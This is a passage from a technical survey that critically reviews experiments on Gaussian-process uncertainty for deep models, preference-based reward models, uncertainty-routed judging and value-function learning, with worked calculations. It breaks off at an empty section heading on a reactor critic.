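A deep Gaussian process replaces the network with layers of Gaussian processes, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. It therefore also models uncertainty in the features, which a deep kernel ignores. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof, 2025) compares two such models with an ensemble of neural networks on regression with 45,730 protein structures (9 features each) and seizure detection with 11,500 brain recordings (178 features each).

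The second of the two models, the deep sigma point process, replaces random sampling between layers with a few learned points and also changes the training objective. For a single layer with Gaussian noise, an observation $y$ contributes

$$\underbrace{\log \mathcal{N}(y \mid \mu, \sigma^2) - \frac{v}{2\sigma^2}}_{\text{ELBO}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\log \mathcal{N}(y \mid \mu, \sigma^2 + v)}_{\text{sigma point objective}},$$

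where $\mu$ and $v$ are the predicted mean and variance of the function. The ELBO's term always falls as $v$ rises, whereas the other is highest when $\sigma^2 + v$ matches the squared error. The new objective therefore trains the intervals to fit the errors directly.

| | Regression, mean absolute error | Regression, calibration error | Classification, accuracy | Classification, calibration error |
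|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Gaussian process | 3.43 | 0.132 | 91.2% | 0.054 |
| Deep sigma point process | 4.02 | 0.026 | 96.9% | 0.035 |
| Ensemble | 5.53 | 0.112 | 97.6% | 0.040 |

For regression, the calibration error is the average gap between stated and actual coverage. The sigma point model was the best calibrated in both tasks. The ordinary deep Gaussian process was overconfident in regression at nearly every confidence level, although its point predictions were the most accurate.

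van der Lende and colleagues then corrupted the test inputs in five ways, including added noise, missing features and outliers, at increasing severity. Their abstract credits the ensemble with better calibration under these shifts, but the regression results do not support that. The ensemble's calibration error stayed near 0.11 throughout, while the sigma point model's rose gradually and was still the lowest at most severities. The ordinary deep Gaussian process started worst and deteriorated most. In seizure detection, the sigma point model usually had the lowest median error, but its calibration varied more between runs and corruptions under strong shifts, and its accuracy fell faster than the ensemble's.

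The ensemble was a weak baseline in the regression task. Its mean absolute error was 5.53 on a target that runs from 0 to 21. If the target's values were evenly spread, predicting the midpoint every time would give a lower error, 5.25. The ensemble's stable calibration error therefore means little, since it had learned so little about the target. With only two tabular datasets, the firmest conclusion is that the training objective can greatly affect calibration.

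Better noise estimates can also improve coverage. *Onsager-Machlup Posterior Transport for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports coverage for two deep Gaussian process methods on seven small regression datasets. When the noise was estimated from the training errors, coverage was within 0.08 of the stated level in every case and within 0.025 on five datasets.

Coverage of observed outcomes is a weak test of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the model's error about the function has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the model's epistemic uncertainty were zero everywhere, its 95 percent intervals would still contain 94 percent of outcomes. The model would nearly pass the coverage test, but a penalty on uncertain rewards would have no effect.

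### SIKA-GP on images and short requests

Zhao, Tuo and Tian (2026), in *SIKA-GP*, avoid high-dimensional distances altogether. They give each learned feature its own one-dimensional Gaussian process and add up the results:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} f_j(x_j).$$

The inducing points for each feature lie on a regular grid. With the kernel $e^{-\theta|x-x'|}$, the model can be written in terms of basis functions, most of which are zero at any given input. With 129 inducing points per feature, only 9 basis functions are nonzero, and with 1,025, only 12 are, so large grids require little extra computation.

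The sum makes a strong assumption about unfamiliar combinations. With two features, it implies

$$f(a,a) = f(a,0) + f(0,a) - f(0,0).$$

A model that has observed the three inputs on the right therefore has low variance at $(a,a)$, even if none of its observations has both features equal to $a$. A squared-exponential kernel on both features would leave the variance there close to its prior value if $a$ were large. A response that combines familiar qualities in an unfamiliar way could get a low variance unless the network provides a feature for the combination.

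On CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues compared three ways to fit classifiers based on the ResNet-34 image network. The negative log-likelihood is the test log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.3% | 8.7% | 1.03 |
| SIKA-GP, trained together with the network | 76.9% | 4.3% | 1.25 |
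| SIKA-GP, added to a pretrained network | 76.6% | 3.5% | 0.94 |

Training the whole model together halved the calibration error but worsened the log-likelihood, which suggests that the model was very confident in some of its mistakes. Starting from a pretrained network improved both measures. An older deep kernel method, stochastic variational deep kernel learning (SVDKL), fit this dataset poorly when trained in full, but its results came close to SIKA-GP's when it used a pretrained network. These results favour pretraining the features over learning them through the Gaussian process.

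In this additive model, sampling noise hurt calibration more than a coarse grid of inducing points did. On CIFAR-10, going from 5 to 1,025 inducing points per feature raised accuracy only from 94.6 to 94.8 percent and lowered the calibration error only from 4.2 to 4.1 percent. On CIFAR-100, increasing the number of random samples per training step from 1 to 20 cut the calibration error from 6.5 to 4.3 percent.

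The language test used CLINC150, a dataset of short requests to a digital assistant. Each request either has one of 150 known purposes or is out of scope. Zhao and colleagues trained only on the in-scope requests, using features from DistilBERT, a small language model. They cut each request to 48 tokens and reduced its 768 features to 256. They measured how well uncertainty separated out-of-scope from in-scope requests using the AUROC, the probability that a random out-of-scope request gets a higher uncertainty than a random in-scope one.

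| | AUROC | Training time per pass, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| SVDKL | 0.841 ± 0.009 | 9.4 |
| DAK, an additive model without the sparse basis | 0.849 ± 0.008 | 6.2 |
| SIKA-GP | 0.859 ± 0.008 | 3.4 |

The gain in speed is clear, but the gain in detection is only about one or two standard deviations. The comparison also lacks DistilBERT with an ordinary output layer, so it cannot show that any of the Gaussian processes detects unfamiliar requests better than a plain classifier.

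Zhao and colleagues report lower calibration error for SIKA-GP, but SVDKL had the lowest error on the out-of-scope measure, at 5.3 percent against 5.4 for the others. It is unclear what those out-of-scope errors represent, because the paper also reports about 88 percent accuracy there, and a classifier with only the 150 known labels can never be right about an out-of-scope request.

### Other tests on embeddings

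Few experiments with Gaussian processes on language-model embeddings measure calibration, and the closest evidence often comes from related methods. *Uncertainty-driven Embedding Convolution* (2025) fits a last-layer Laplace approximation to text embeddings and tests it on a yes-or-no task built from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries. Every version was better calibrated than the original embeddings, even one fitted to about 75 examples. That is too few to identify which regions of the embedding space are familiar, so much of that gain probably came from making all the probabilities less extreme.

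*Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models* (2025) reduces the dimension of image and text embeddings by learning a compact set of coordinates from which Gaussian processes reconstruct them. Uncertainty about an input's position in those coordinates adds to its variance, so an ambiguous input gets a wider interval. However, placing each new embedding requires a separate optimisation, which would be a serious burden for a reward model that scores every sampled response.

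At the other extreme, *GPEC* applies an SVGP with 11 inducing points to whole sequences of 96 tokens. Each token has 3,072 features, so each input has 294,912 dimensions. If those dimensions were independent and the lengthscale suited the average distance between inputs, 11 random inducing points would leave 68 percent of the prior variance at a new input, however much data the model had. Such a model can still improve the mean if the inputs have a simpler structure, but its variance needs a separate test.

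### From short requests to long responses

Tests on images and short requests can show that a Gaussian process runs efficiently on learned features and that its uncertainty rises when the subject is new. Scoring long responses is a different problem, because a 1,000-token proof can have a familiar subject and style but be wrong in one line. Zhao and colleagues also measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, while a reward model needs the epistemic variance of the difference in reward between two responses. Tests of SNGP on preference data are closer to reward modeling.

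Detection rates that look good on a balanced test can also be inadequate when unfamiliar responses are rare. Suppose the uncertainty scores of familiar and unfamiliar responses follow normal distributions with equal variance, and the AUROC is 0.859, as for SIKA-GP. A threshold that catches 80 percent of the unfamiliar responses also flags 25 percent of the familiar ones. If 1 response in 100 is unfamiliar, about 3 percent of the flagged responses are unfamiliar.

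Developers can run a more relevant test before collecting any preference labels. They can take correct long responses, insert a single error in each, and measure how far the hidden state moves relative to the lengthscale. If it moves by a tenth of a lengthscale and the kernel is squared-exponential, the difference in reward between the two versions has a prior standard deviation only a tenth of that of a single reward. Under this prior, the error is very unlikely to change the reward much.

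## Experiments on learning rewards from comparisons

Researchers fitted Gaussian processes to human comparisons more than a decade before reward models for language models became common. The early experiments used small datasets and mostly hand-designed features, but they include the most direct tests of inducing points on preference data.

### Inducing points on written arguments

Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, modelled how convincing people find arguments from online debates. Crowd workers had read pairs of arguments and picked the more convincing one. The data cover 16 topics with two opposing sides each. Each model trained on 31 of the 32 sides and predicted comparisons on the remaining one. Each of the 1,052 arguments has 32,310 features, of which 32,010 are linguistic measures, such as word and grammar counts,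 and 300 are from averaged word embeddings. The function to learn, "convincingness", plays the same role as a reward. Simpson and Gurevych gave it a Gaussian process prior, used 500 k-means++ centres as inducing points and trained on random batches of comparisons.

The experiments used two versions of the labels. The clean version has 11,642 comparisons and leaves out those on which workers disagreed. The raw version has 16,927 labels, one per pair, including 3,698 from workers who could not decide. The tests used clean labels in both cases. The table gives accuracy and cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-likelihood per comparison. Lower cross-entropy is better, and a model that always predicts 50 percent scores 0.69.

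| Model | Accuracy, clean labels | Cross-entropy, clean labels | Accuracy, raw labels | Cross-entropy, raw labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 79% | 0.47 | 70% | 0.58 |
| Recurrent neural network | 77% | 0.57 | 73% | 0.55 |
| Gaussian process classifier on pairs, no reward function | 81% | 0.43 | 73% | 0.53 |
| Gaussian process on rewards, inducing points | 79% | 0.47 | 77% | 0.50 |

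The support vector machine, which has no reward function, was best on clean labels but lost eight points of accuracy with raw ones, while the reward-based model lost only two. A reward function forces predictions to agree with a single ranking, so consistent labels can outweigh contradictory ones. The comparison is not entirely even, because the reward-based model could also learn from undecided labels, which the support vector machine could not use.

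These results use lengthscales set from the median distance between arguments in each feature. Learning the lengthscales from the data instead raised accuracy on clean labels from 79 to 80 percent but worsened cross-entropy from 0.47 to 0.51. It also took about two hours per test rather than ten minutes. The classification studies also found that this kind of objective can favour kernel settings that give worse probabilities.

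With the 300 embedding features alone, the reward-based model was right 71 percent of the time, but its cross-entropy was 1.12, far worse than predicting 50 percent for every pair, so it must have been very confident in many of its mistakes. This result is the worst and also the most relevant to language models, because a dense embedding is much closer to a language model's hidden state than thousands of grammar counts are.

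The experiment is also only a mild test of compression, because there was about one inducing point for every two arguments and a full kernel matrix for 1,052 arguments needs only 9 MB. Accuracy levelled off as Simpson and Gurevych added inducing points, but the placement of the points still mattered. When they repeated the k-means++ step with 20 random seeds and tested on one side of one topic, accuracy had a standard deviation of three percentage points. They did not measure calibration error or coverage.

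### Separating the raters from the consensus

A year later, Simpson and Gurevych extended the model to people who disagree. The reward that person $u$ gives to item $x$ becomes

$$f(x,u) = t(x) + \sum_{c=1}^{C} v_c(x)\,w_c(u),$$

where $t$ is the consensus, each $v_c$ is a pattern of taste, and $w_c(u)$ is how strongly the person shares it. All of these functions have Gaussian process priors and inducing points.

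On the raw argument labels, which came from 1,442 workers, the extension raised accuracy in predicting the consensus from 77 to 79 percent, while cross-entropy went from 0.51 to 0.52. For individual workers' choices, accuracy rose from 71 to 72 percent and cross-entropy worsened from 0.56 to 0.58. Modelling the disagreement therefore made predictions of the winner slightly more accurate but did not improve the predicted probabilities.

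The benefit was larger on a dataset of sushi preferences, with 5,000 people and ten training comparisons from each. The joint model had a cross-entropy of 0.50 and an accuracy of 76 percent, compared with 0.60 and 75 percent for a separate model per person, and 0.62 and 65 percent for one model that ignored individual differences.

A smaller sushi dataset allowed a direct comparison of results with and without inducing points. With 100 people and 20 comparisons each, accuracy was 84 percent in both cases, and cross-entropy was 0.33 with inducing points and 0.34 without. With five comparisons each, the differences were also within the variation between repeats. The approximation did not visibly worsen the results, but the dataset had only ten kinds of sushi, so there was little to compress.

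The argument experiment also provides an example of a kernel that works with tens of thousands of features. To keep the kernel values from shrinking to zero, Simpson and Gurevych set each feature's lengthscale to its median distance multiplied by $20\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of features. They chose the factor of 20 by accuracy on the training set. Their kernel is a product of one-dimensional Matérn kernels, so two arguments that differ by the median amount in every feature have a prior correlation of about 0.996. The function is then nearly linear over the data, as in the high-dimensional searches that succeeded with long lengthscales.

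With this kernel, arguments share nearly all the prior uncertainty in their scores. Each score has a prior standard deviation of about 10, but the difference between two arguments' scores has a prior standard deviation of only 0.87.

### Learning a robot's reward from 15 questions

When each comparison takes a person's time, the model's uncertainty can help choose the next question. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh et al., 2020) does this for a robot arm that plays a version of mini-golf. A person watches two shots and picks the better one, and the model learns a reward over two features, the shot's speed and angle. The Gaussian process uses a Laplace approximation and no inducing points, which is practical with so few questions. The paper fixes the reward at a reference point $r$ to zero to remove the arbitrary constant in the rewards.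 With unit prior variance, this changes the kernel to $k(a,b) - k(a,r)\,k(b,r)$.

The next question is the one whose answer should tell the model most about the reward function. If $p$ is the probability that the first option wins given the true rewards, the expected information gain is

$$I = h\big(\mathbb{E}[p]\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[h(p)\big], \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The first term measures the total uncertainty about the answer, and the second subtracts the part that would remain even if the rewards were known. For example, suppose one pair has a reward difference with mean 0 and variance 0.2, and another has a difference with mean 2 and variance 4. With a probit likelihood and unit noise, the predicted win probabilities are 50 and 81 percent, and the expected information gains are 0.08 and 0.38 bits. Comparing the second pair is more useful, even though the answer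 is easier to guess, because its reward difference is much more uncertain.

Ten people each answered 15 questions for each of three methods: a Gaussian process with chosen questions, the same model with random questions, and a linear reward with chosen questions. The methods then predicted 74, 62 and 62 percent of the answers to five further random questions per person. The 12-point difference amounts to about six of the 50 test answers. Participants also rated the best shot that each method had learned on a scale from 1 to 9, and the averages were 6.9, 5.1 and 3.4, in the same order. A linear reward can be highest only at extreme speeds and angles, so its shots usually missed targets in the middle.

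The measured advantage of choosing questions over asking random ones depends on the test set. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues used a deliberately diverse test set because most random movements were uninteresting, such as a robot never touching the object. They warn that on a test set full of such movements, random questions could look as good as chosen ones or better. A reward-model benchmark could be misleading in the same way if most of its pairs are easy.

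Simpson and Gurevych ran a similar experiment with arguments, but selected the pairs whose predicted probability was closest to 50 percent. In the example above, this rule would select the less informative question. Their Gaussian process reached 70 percent accuracy with 100 labels, which neither the support vector machine nor the recurrent network reached with 400. But they selected pairs for all three models by this rule, using each model's own predictions, and did not compare it with random selection. The experiment therefore shows that the Gaussian process learns well from little data, but does not show that its uncertainty reduced the number of labels needed.

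### Sending doubtful pairs to a stronger judge

The closest test on a modern language model comes from Xu and colleagues, who used uncertainty to decide when to consult a slower but more accurate judge. They fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 comparisons from the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset to produce the pairwise reward model described earlier, whose SNGP head uses random features instead of inducing points. They trained it for two passes over the data, then computed the posterior covariance in a third.

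The model's uncertainty score for a pair is $u = \sqrt{1 + 10v}$, where $v$ is the pair's posterior variance. When $u$ exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. Dividing the predicted difference by $u$ makes the probability less extreme but never changes the predicted winner.

Adding the Gaussian process head had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell from 80.1 to 79.3 percent on 352 validation pairs, a difference of about three pairs, and from 87.7 to 87.3 percent on RewardBench. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark in which style can distract from small content errors, it fell from 68.7 to 68.0 percent.

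The next table gives accuracy on RM-Bench when 5,270 of the 11,943 pairs (44.1 percent) went to the judge. Random routing sent the same number of pairs.

| Pairs | Reward model alone | Random routing | Routing by uncertainty | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| Easy | 87.2% | 91.0% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Normal | 72.0% | 81.3% | 86.9% | 91.3% |
| Hard | 44.9% | 59.1% | 65.3% | 78.9% |

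Routing pairs to the judge by uncertainty achieved 69 percent of the improvement that would come from using the judge on every pair, compared with 45 percent for random routing. The share was 94 percent on easy pairs but only 60 percent on hard ones, where a familiar style can hide an error and the reward model did worse than chance.

The advantage fell to 1.6 points when only 10.7 percent of pairs went to the judge, and to 0.2 points at 2 percent. The judge also took longer on pairs with high uncertainty. With 44.1 percent of pairs sent to the judge, routing by uncertainty took 3,007 seconds and random routing took 2,615. Interpolating between the reported times suggests that the advantage at equal time would be about 3.4 points instead of 4.8.

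The link between uncertainty and error is weak for individual pairs. Xu and colleagues report a negative rank correlation between accuracy and uncertainty, with p-values below $10^{-29}$ on RewardBench and $10^{-136}$ on RM-Bench. These p-values are so small mostly because there are many pairs. If the correlations are over individual pairs, their magnitude is only about 0.2. On RM-Bench, an incorrect prediction would then have higher uncertainty than a correct one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

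Some of the gain from routing by uncertainty may also come from identifying each pair's subject. The judge was far more accurate than the reward model on mathematics (95.7 against 59.5 percent) and code (87.8 against 54.2), but similar on safety. The overall score is the average of the four subject scores, so sending all the mathematics and code pairs, and no others, to the judge would score 85.5 percent. If those subjects make up 57 percent of the pairs, using the same 5,270 calls on randomly chosen mathematics and code pairs would score about 81.5 percent, almost as high as routing by uncertainty.

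The subject of the pairs cannot explain the whole result, however. On the ordinary chat pairs in RewardBench, the combination scored 98.3 percent with 42.5 percent of all pairs routed, higher than both the reward model (95.8) and the judge (95.5). The variance must therefore have identified some pairs that the reward model got wrong and the judge got right. On RewardBench as a whole, routing by uncertainty scored 91.6 percent, above random routing (89.1) but below the judge alone (92.3).

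Xu and colleagues compare routing by epistemic uncertainty only with random routing. A more informative baseline would send the judge the pairs whose predicted win probability is closest to 50 percent, a rule any reward model can apply without a Gaussian process. Xu and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty should work better because a judge helps little when raters would split evenly, but they don't test this.

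The size of the variance is as questionable as its ranking. A score of 1.45, the paper's highest threshold, corresponds to a variance of 0.11, and only 2 percent of RM-Bench pairs exceeded it. Under the reported settings, the prior variance would be about 1,000. So after 6,766 comparisons, the variance for 98 percent of the pairs in an unfamiliar benchmark had fallen to about a ten-thousandth of its prior value or less. Either the learned features place nearly all new pairs close to the training data, or the 4,096 shared random features have made the variance level off too low. The scores are still informative, since they were higher on both benchmarks than on HelpSteer2. But the paper reports no calibration error, and the multiplier of 10 would need recalibrating before the scores could be used as intervals.

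Xu and colleagues also trained language models with the routed rewards, using four responses to each of about 19,500 prompts. The model trained without routing won 28.1 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult open-ended questions, and 25.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0 after a correction for length. The table shows the win rates with routing.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard, by uncertainty | Arena-Hard, random | AlpacaEval, by uncertainty | AlpacaEval, random |
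|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% | 26.3% | 25.7% |
| About 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% | 26.3% | 25.1% |
| About 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% | 26.5% | 26.0% |

Routing by uncertainty was ahead in every row, but the Arena-Hard figures have margins of error of about two points either way. Random routing at 6.5 percent did worse on that benchmark than no routing, even though the judge is more accurate than the reward model, which gives an idea of how noisy the scores are. On MT-Bench, a third benchmark, which is scored from 1 to 10, results ranged from 7.63 to 7.71 with uncertainty routing, compared with 7.65 without routing. These experiments suggest a small benefit to the trained model but do not establish one.

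### Comparing uncertainty methods on the same data

Xu and colleagues tested one method, so their results do not show whether a different source of uncertainty would have worked better. *RewardUQ* compares four methods on the same data:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small heads | Disagreement among 20 two-layer networks | Frozen |
| Ensemble of adapters | Disagreement among 8 LoRA adapters | Fine-tuned |
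| Dropout | Variation across 20 random dropout masks | Fine-tuned |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation over the last layer | Frozen |

The dropout method trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and computes a reward from how much more probable training has made a response. None of the four methods uses inducing points, and SNGP is not among them. Only the Bayesian linear head gets its variance directly from a Gaussian process, one with a linear kernel.

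The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000), and a mixture made for the Tulu 3 model (273,000). The starting models were either general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, already trained on about 26 million comparisons. All the tests used RewardBench.

Model size and the choice of starting model affected the results more than the uncertainty method did. The two methods with frozen features did worse than the two fine-tuning methods when they started from a general-purpose model, but they improved greatly when they started from a Skywork reward model. The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings but scored below the ensemble of small heads on UltraFeedback. Gains diminished as models grew, which the authors attribute to greater overconfidence.

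This supports starting an inducing-point model from good frozen features too. But a head on frozen features treats them as certain, so its variance would not reflect any bias they picked up from the 26 million comparisons used to train them.

The methods differed less clearly in calibration. In the plots for Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, every method had a calibration error below 0.1 for the predicted probabilities and below 0.01 for the bounds. However, intervals that are too wide do not increase the error of the bounds. This error rose sharply for the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter model, which the authors interpret as overfitting.

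The ranking score has weaknesses of its own. It calls a prediction "confident" if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. If $W$ is the share of correct predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ are the shares of all predictions that are confident and correct, and confident and wrong, the score is

$$\frac{C_T}{W + 0.2\,(1-W)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-W) + 0.2\,W}.$$

A model that has 80 percent accuracy and is confident in 40 percent of its correct predictions but only 10 percent of its wrong ones has informative uncertainty, and it scores 0.33. A model with the same accuracy and zero-width intervals is confident in every prediction, including the wrong ones, and it scores 0.40. Settings with high calibration errors are discarded first, but a model with zero-width intervals would pass that filter if its predicted probabilities were accurate enough.

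Judging confidence by whether two separate intervals overlap also ignores their covariance. If each interval extends $\beta$ standard deviations either side of the score, the intervals separate only when the lead exceeds $\beta(u_a + u_b)$, where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the standard deviations of the two scores. If these are equal and the scores have correlation $\rho$, that lead equals

$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

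standard deviations of the difference. The linear head used $\beta = 0.5$, so a confident prediction needed a lead of 1.0 standard deviation at a correlation of 0.5, and 3.2 at a correlation of 0.95. The ensemble of small heads and the dropout method used $\beta = 2$, which makes those figures four times as large. The same word therefore describes very different levels of evidence, and some of the linear head's lead in the rankings may come from its smaller multiplier.

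All four methods could estimate the uncertainty of the difference between two scores with almost no extra work. An ensemble, for instance, can subtract the scores within each member before computing the spread. Re-ranking the methods by how well they estimate this uncertainty would be more relevant to choosing between responses.

### Cheaper ways to choose labels

Some active-learning methods are simpler to add to an existing network than an inducing-point model. Cercola and colleagues use a Laplace approximation over the last layer of a small reward model based on Pythia-70M. The language model generates several responses to a prompt, and the method draws a random reward for each from the posterior and selects the response with the highest. It then pairs that response with another that is either likely to be strong or has the most uncertain probability of beating it. The labels came from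 PairRM, another reward model, rather than from people.

| Choice of pair | Accuracy, 1,400 comparisons | Accuracy, 3,500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| Most uncertain opponent | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Equal mix of the two rules | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Strong opponent | 59.3% | 63.5% |

The first column averages three runs and the second comes from one. The largest gains over random pairs are 3.6 and 8.6 percentage points, respectively. Random selection did worse with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400, so the noise is considerable. With 3,500 comparisons, choosing strong opponents beat choosing uncertain ones by nearly five points. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training on better responses, although uncertainty still influenced the choice of the first response. Cercola and colleagues do not report how many labels the method saves for a given accuracy on this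 task.

One experiment compares the neural method with a Gaussian process on a standard optimisation problem, finding the lowest point of a curved valley from comparisons alone. In five dimensions, the neural method reached the Gaussian process's final error with 200 fewer comparisons. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons. The implementation probably caused this failure, because 650 comparisons involve at most 1,300 inputs, and a kernel matrix for those takes 14 MB. The Gaussian process also had no inducing points, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a sparse Gaussian process would compare.

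Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep some uncertainty about the whole network by restricting its weights to a small subspace. They write the weights as

$$\theta = \theta_* + Az,$$

where $\theta_*$ comes from ordinary training on a small initial dataset, $z$ is a short vector and the matrix $A$ is fixed. The columns of $A$ are the main directions in which the weights moved during that training. An extended Kalman filter, which treats the network as linear around its current estimate, updates a Gaussian posterior over $z$ after every comparison. For a network with 100,000 weights and a $z$ of length 200, the covariance matrix has 40,000 entries instead of $10^{10}$.

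On simulated control tasks, Zhou and Biyik report that this method matched or beat four other Bayesian methods for neural networks in calibration and in the number of comparisons it needed. It was also much faster, and its running time grew more slowly with network size. The filter processes only the newest comparison, while an ensemble must retrain every member on all the data so far.

The linearised model is again a Gaussian process. If $J(x)$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights and $z$ has a standard normal prior, its kernel is $J(x)AA^\top J(x')^\top$. Like inducing points, the method summarises the data through a few hundred numbers, but these describe directions in the weights rather than rewards at chosen inputs. The model assigns no uncertainty to weight changes outside those directions, even when an unfamiliar response would require one.

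### The missing test

No published experiment appears to fit an inducing-point Gaussian process to the hidden states of a large language model, train it on comparisons and report how well its intervals are calibrated. The closest evidence justifies trying such a model for ranking pairs by uncertainty, with a Bayesian linear head as the baseline. Neither the argument experiments nor the routing experiment measured coverage, so they don't justify relying on the width of the model's intervals.

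The HelpSteer2 comparisons that Xu and colleagues used would suit a first test. A full preference-kernel matrix for 6,766 comparisons takes about 370 MB, so researchers could fit the same model with and without inducing points and measure the approximation error. To measure coverage, they could generate the labels from a large reward model, as the overoptimisation studies did, so that they know the true reward differences. Including responses from an optimised policy would show whether the intervals widen outside the range of the training data.

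## Experiments on value functions

Researchers have fitted Gaussian processes to value functions since 2003, mostly in simulated control problems with a few state variables. Returns are numbers, so they suit a Gaussian process better than comparisons do. But the returns from neighbouring steps overlap, and many algorithms train a value model partly on its own predictions. Both can make the variance too small, and adding inducing points does not fix either problem.

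### Rewards as observations of a difference

Engel, Mannor and Meir (2003), in *Bayes Meets Bellman*, introduced Gaussian process temporal-difference learning, which uses the equation given earlier, $r_t = V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1}) + \varepsilon_t$. Stacking the equations for a whole run gives $r = Hv + \varepsilon$, where $v$ holds the values of the visited states and each row of $H$ has a 1 for the current state and $-\gamma$ for the next. If $K$ is the kernel matrix of the visited states, $k_*$ their kernel values with a new state and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the noise, the posterior is

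$$m(s_*) = k_*^\top H^\top (HKH^\top + \Sigma)^{-1} r, \qquad v(s_*) = k(s_*,s_*) - k_*^\top H^\top (HKH^\top + \Sigma)^{-1} H k_*.$$

Suppose two states have independent values with prior variance 1, $\gamma = 1$, and one almost noiseless reward links them. This reward determines the gap between the two values but not their level. Each value has a posterior variance of 0.5, and their correlation is 1, so later evidence about one value also changes the estimate of the other.

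The 2003 model assumes that the noise terms $\varepsilon_t$ are independent and equal in size, which is correct only if transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, the noise depends on the next state. Suppose state A gives no reward and leads with equal probability to B, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or to C, which gives a reward of 0 and ends it. With $\gamma = 1$, the true values of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0. The noise in A's equation is then 0.5 whenever B follows and −0.5 whenever C follows. Because the model treats the noise as unrelated to the next state, it underestimates B's value and overestimates C's. With unlimited data, the estimates for A, B and C converge to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, and their variance shrinks to zero even though the estimates for B and C are wrong.

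Engel, Mannor and Meir (2005), in *Reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes*, corrected this with a noise model in which the return from each state is its value plus an independent residual with variance $\sigma^2$. The noise in a reward is then the current residual minus $\gamma$ times the next one, so consecutive noise terms share a residual and $\Sigma = \sigma^2 HH^\top$. They show that, for complete episodes, this model is equivalent to ordinary Gaussian process regression on the observed returns. It recovers the correct values in the three-state example, because B's return is always 1 and C's is always 0.

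"Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes" compares the 2003 and 2005 versions of Gaussian process temporal-difference learning (GPTD) on a random walk over ten states, with 400 episodes per run. When every step moved to the right, both versions reached the same low error. As the steps became more random, the 2003 version converged to wrong values and the 2005 version did not. The experiment measured only the error of the mean, so it does not test the variance.

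The correction assumes that the residuals within a run are independent, which they cannot be. Engel and colleagues call this assumption "clearly wrong" in most realistic problems. The mean still converges, but the standard deviation can be too small. In the earlier example, where 200 successive returns carried about as much information as 11 independent ones, it would be about a quarter of the correct value.

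This early work also used a form of inducing points. The algorithm keeps a dictionary of states and adds a new state only when the existing entries leave too much of that state's prior variance unexplained. In a two-dimensional maze with noisy movements, the dictionary stopped growing at 150 to 160 state-action pairs. *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) restates the model for the values of state-action pairs.

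### Why bootstrapped targets make the variance too small

Most value models in reinforcement learning are trained on bootstrapped targets, $r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1})$. Ordinary regression on these targets leaves out the uncertainty in $\hat V(s_{t+1})$. In the example of two states linked by one almost noiseless reward, this regression would give the first state a variance near zero instead of 0.5.

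The missing variance accumulates along a run. Consider a long chain of states with $\gamma = 0.99$, in which the agent has visited each state 100 times and the rewards have a noise variance of 1. Assume also that the prior is broad and the states are too far apart to inform each other. Regression on the targets gives every value a variance of $1/100$. But the error in each estimate also includes the errors in all later estimates, discounted, so the correct variance is

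$$0.01\,(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \cdots) = \frac{0.01}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 0.50.$$

The standard deviation is therefore seven times too small, and a nominal 95 percent interval contains the true value only 22 percent of the time. Refitting the model to updated targets can improve the mean, but each refit computes the variance the same way and again returns 0.01.

*Bayesian Bellman Operators* (2021) criticises several existing methods for treating the target and the value as independent variables, which prevents uncertainty from passing correctly from one to the other. One remedy is to add the next state's variance explicitly. In the chain, the recursion $u(s) = 0.01 + \gamma^2 u(s')$ gives the correct answer, and *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) uses a similar recursion to bound the posterior variance in more general problems. Temporal-difference Gaussian processes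 don't need this step because they treat the next state's value as unknown.

Newer methods still make the simpler assumption. *GP--RL--MPC* models its value targets with independent noise and describes the resulting variance as conditional on the fitted model's assumptions. *Deep Gaussian Process Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) fits a deep sigma point process to value targets and samples values from it when estimating how good each action was. These samples come from the predicted distribution of the *target*, which includes noise that more data would not remove, so a state with very random returns can look as uncertain as one the agent has hardly visited.

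### A reactor critic with 94 percent coverage

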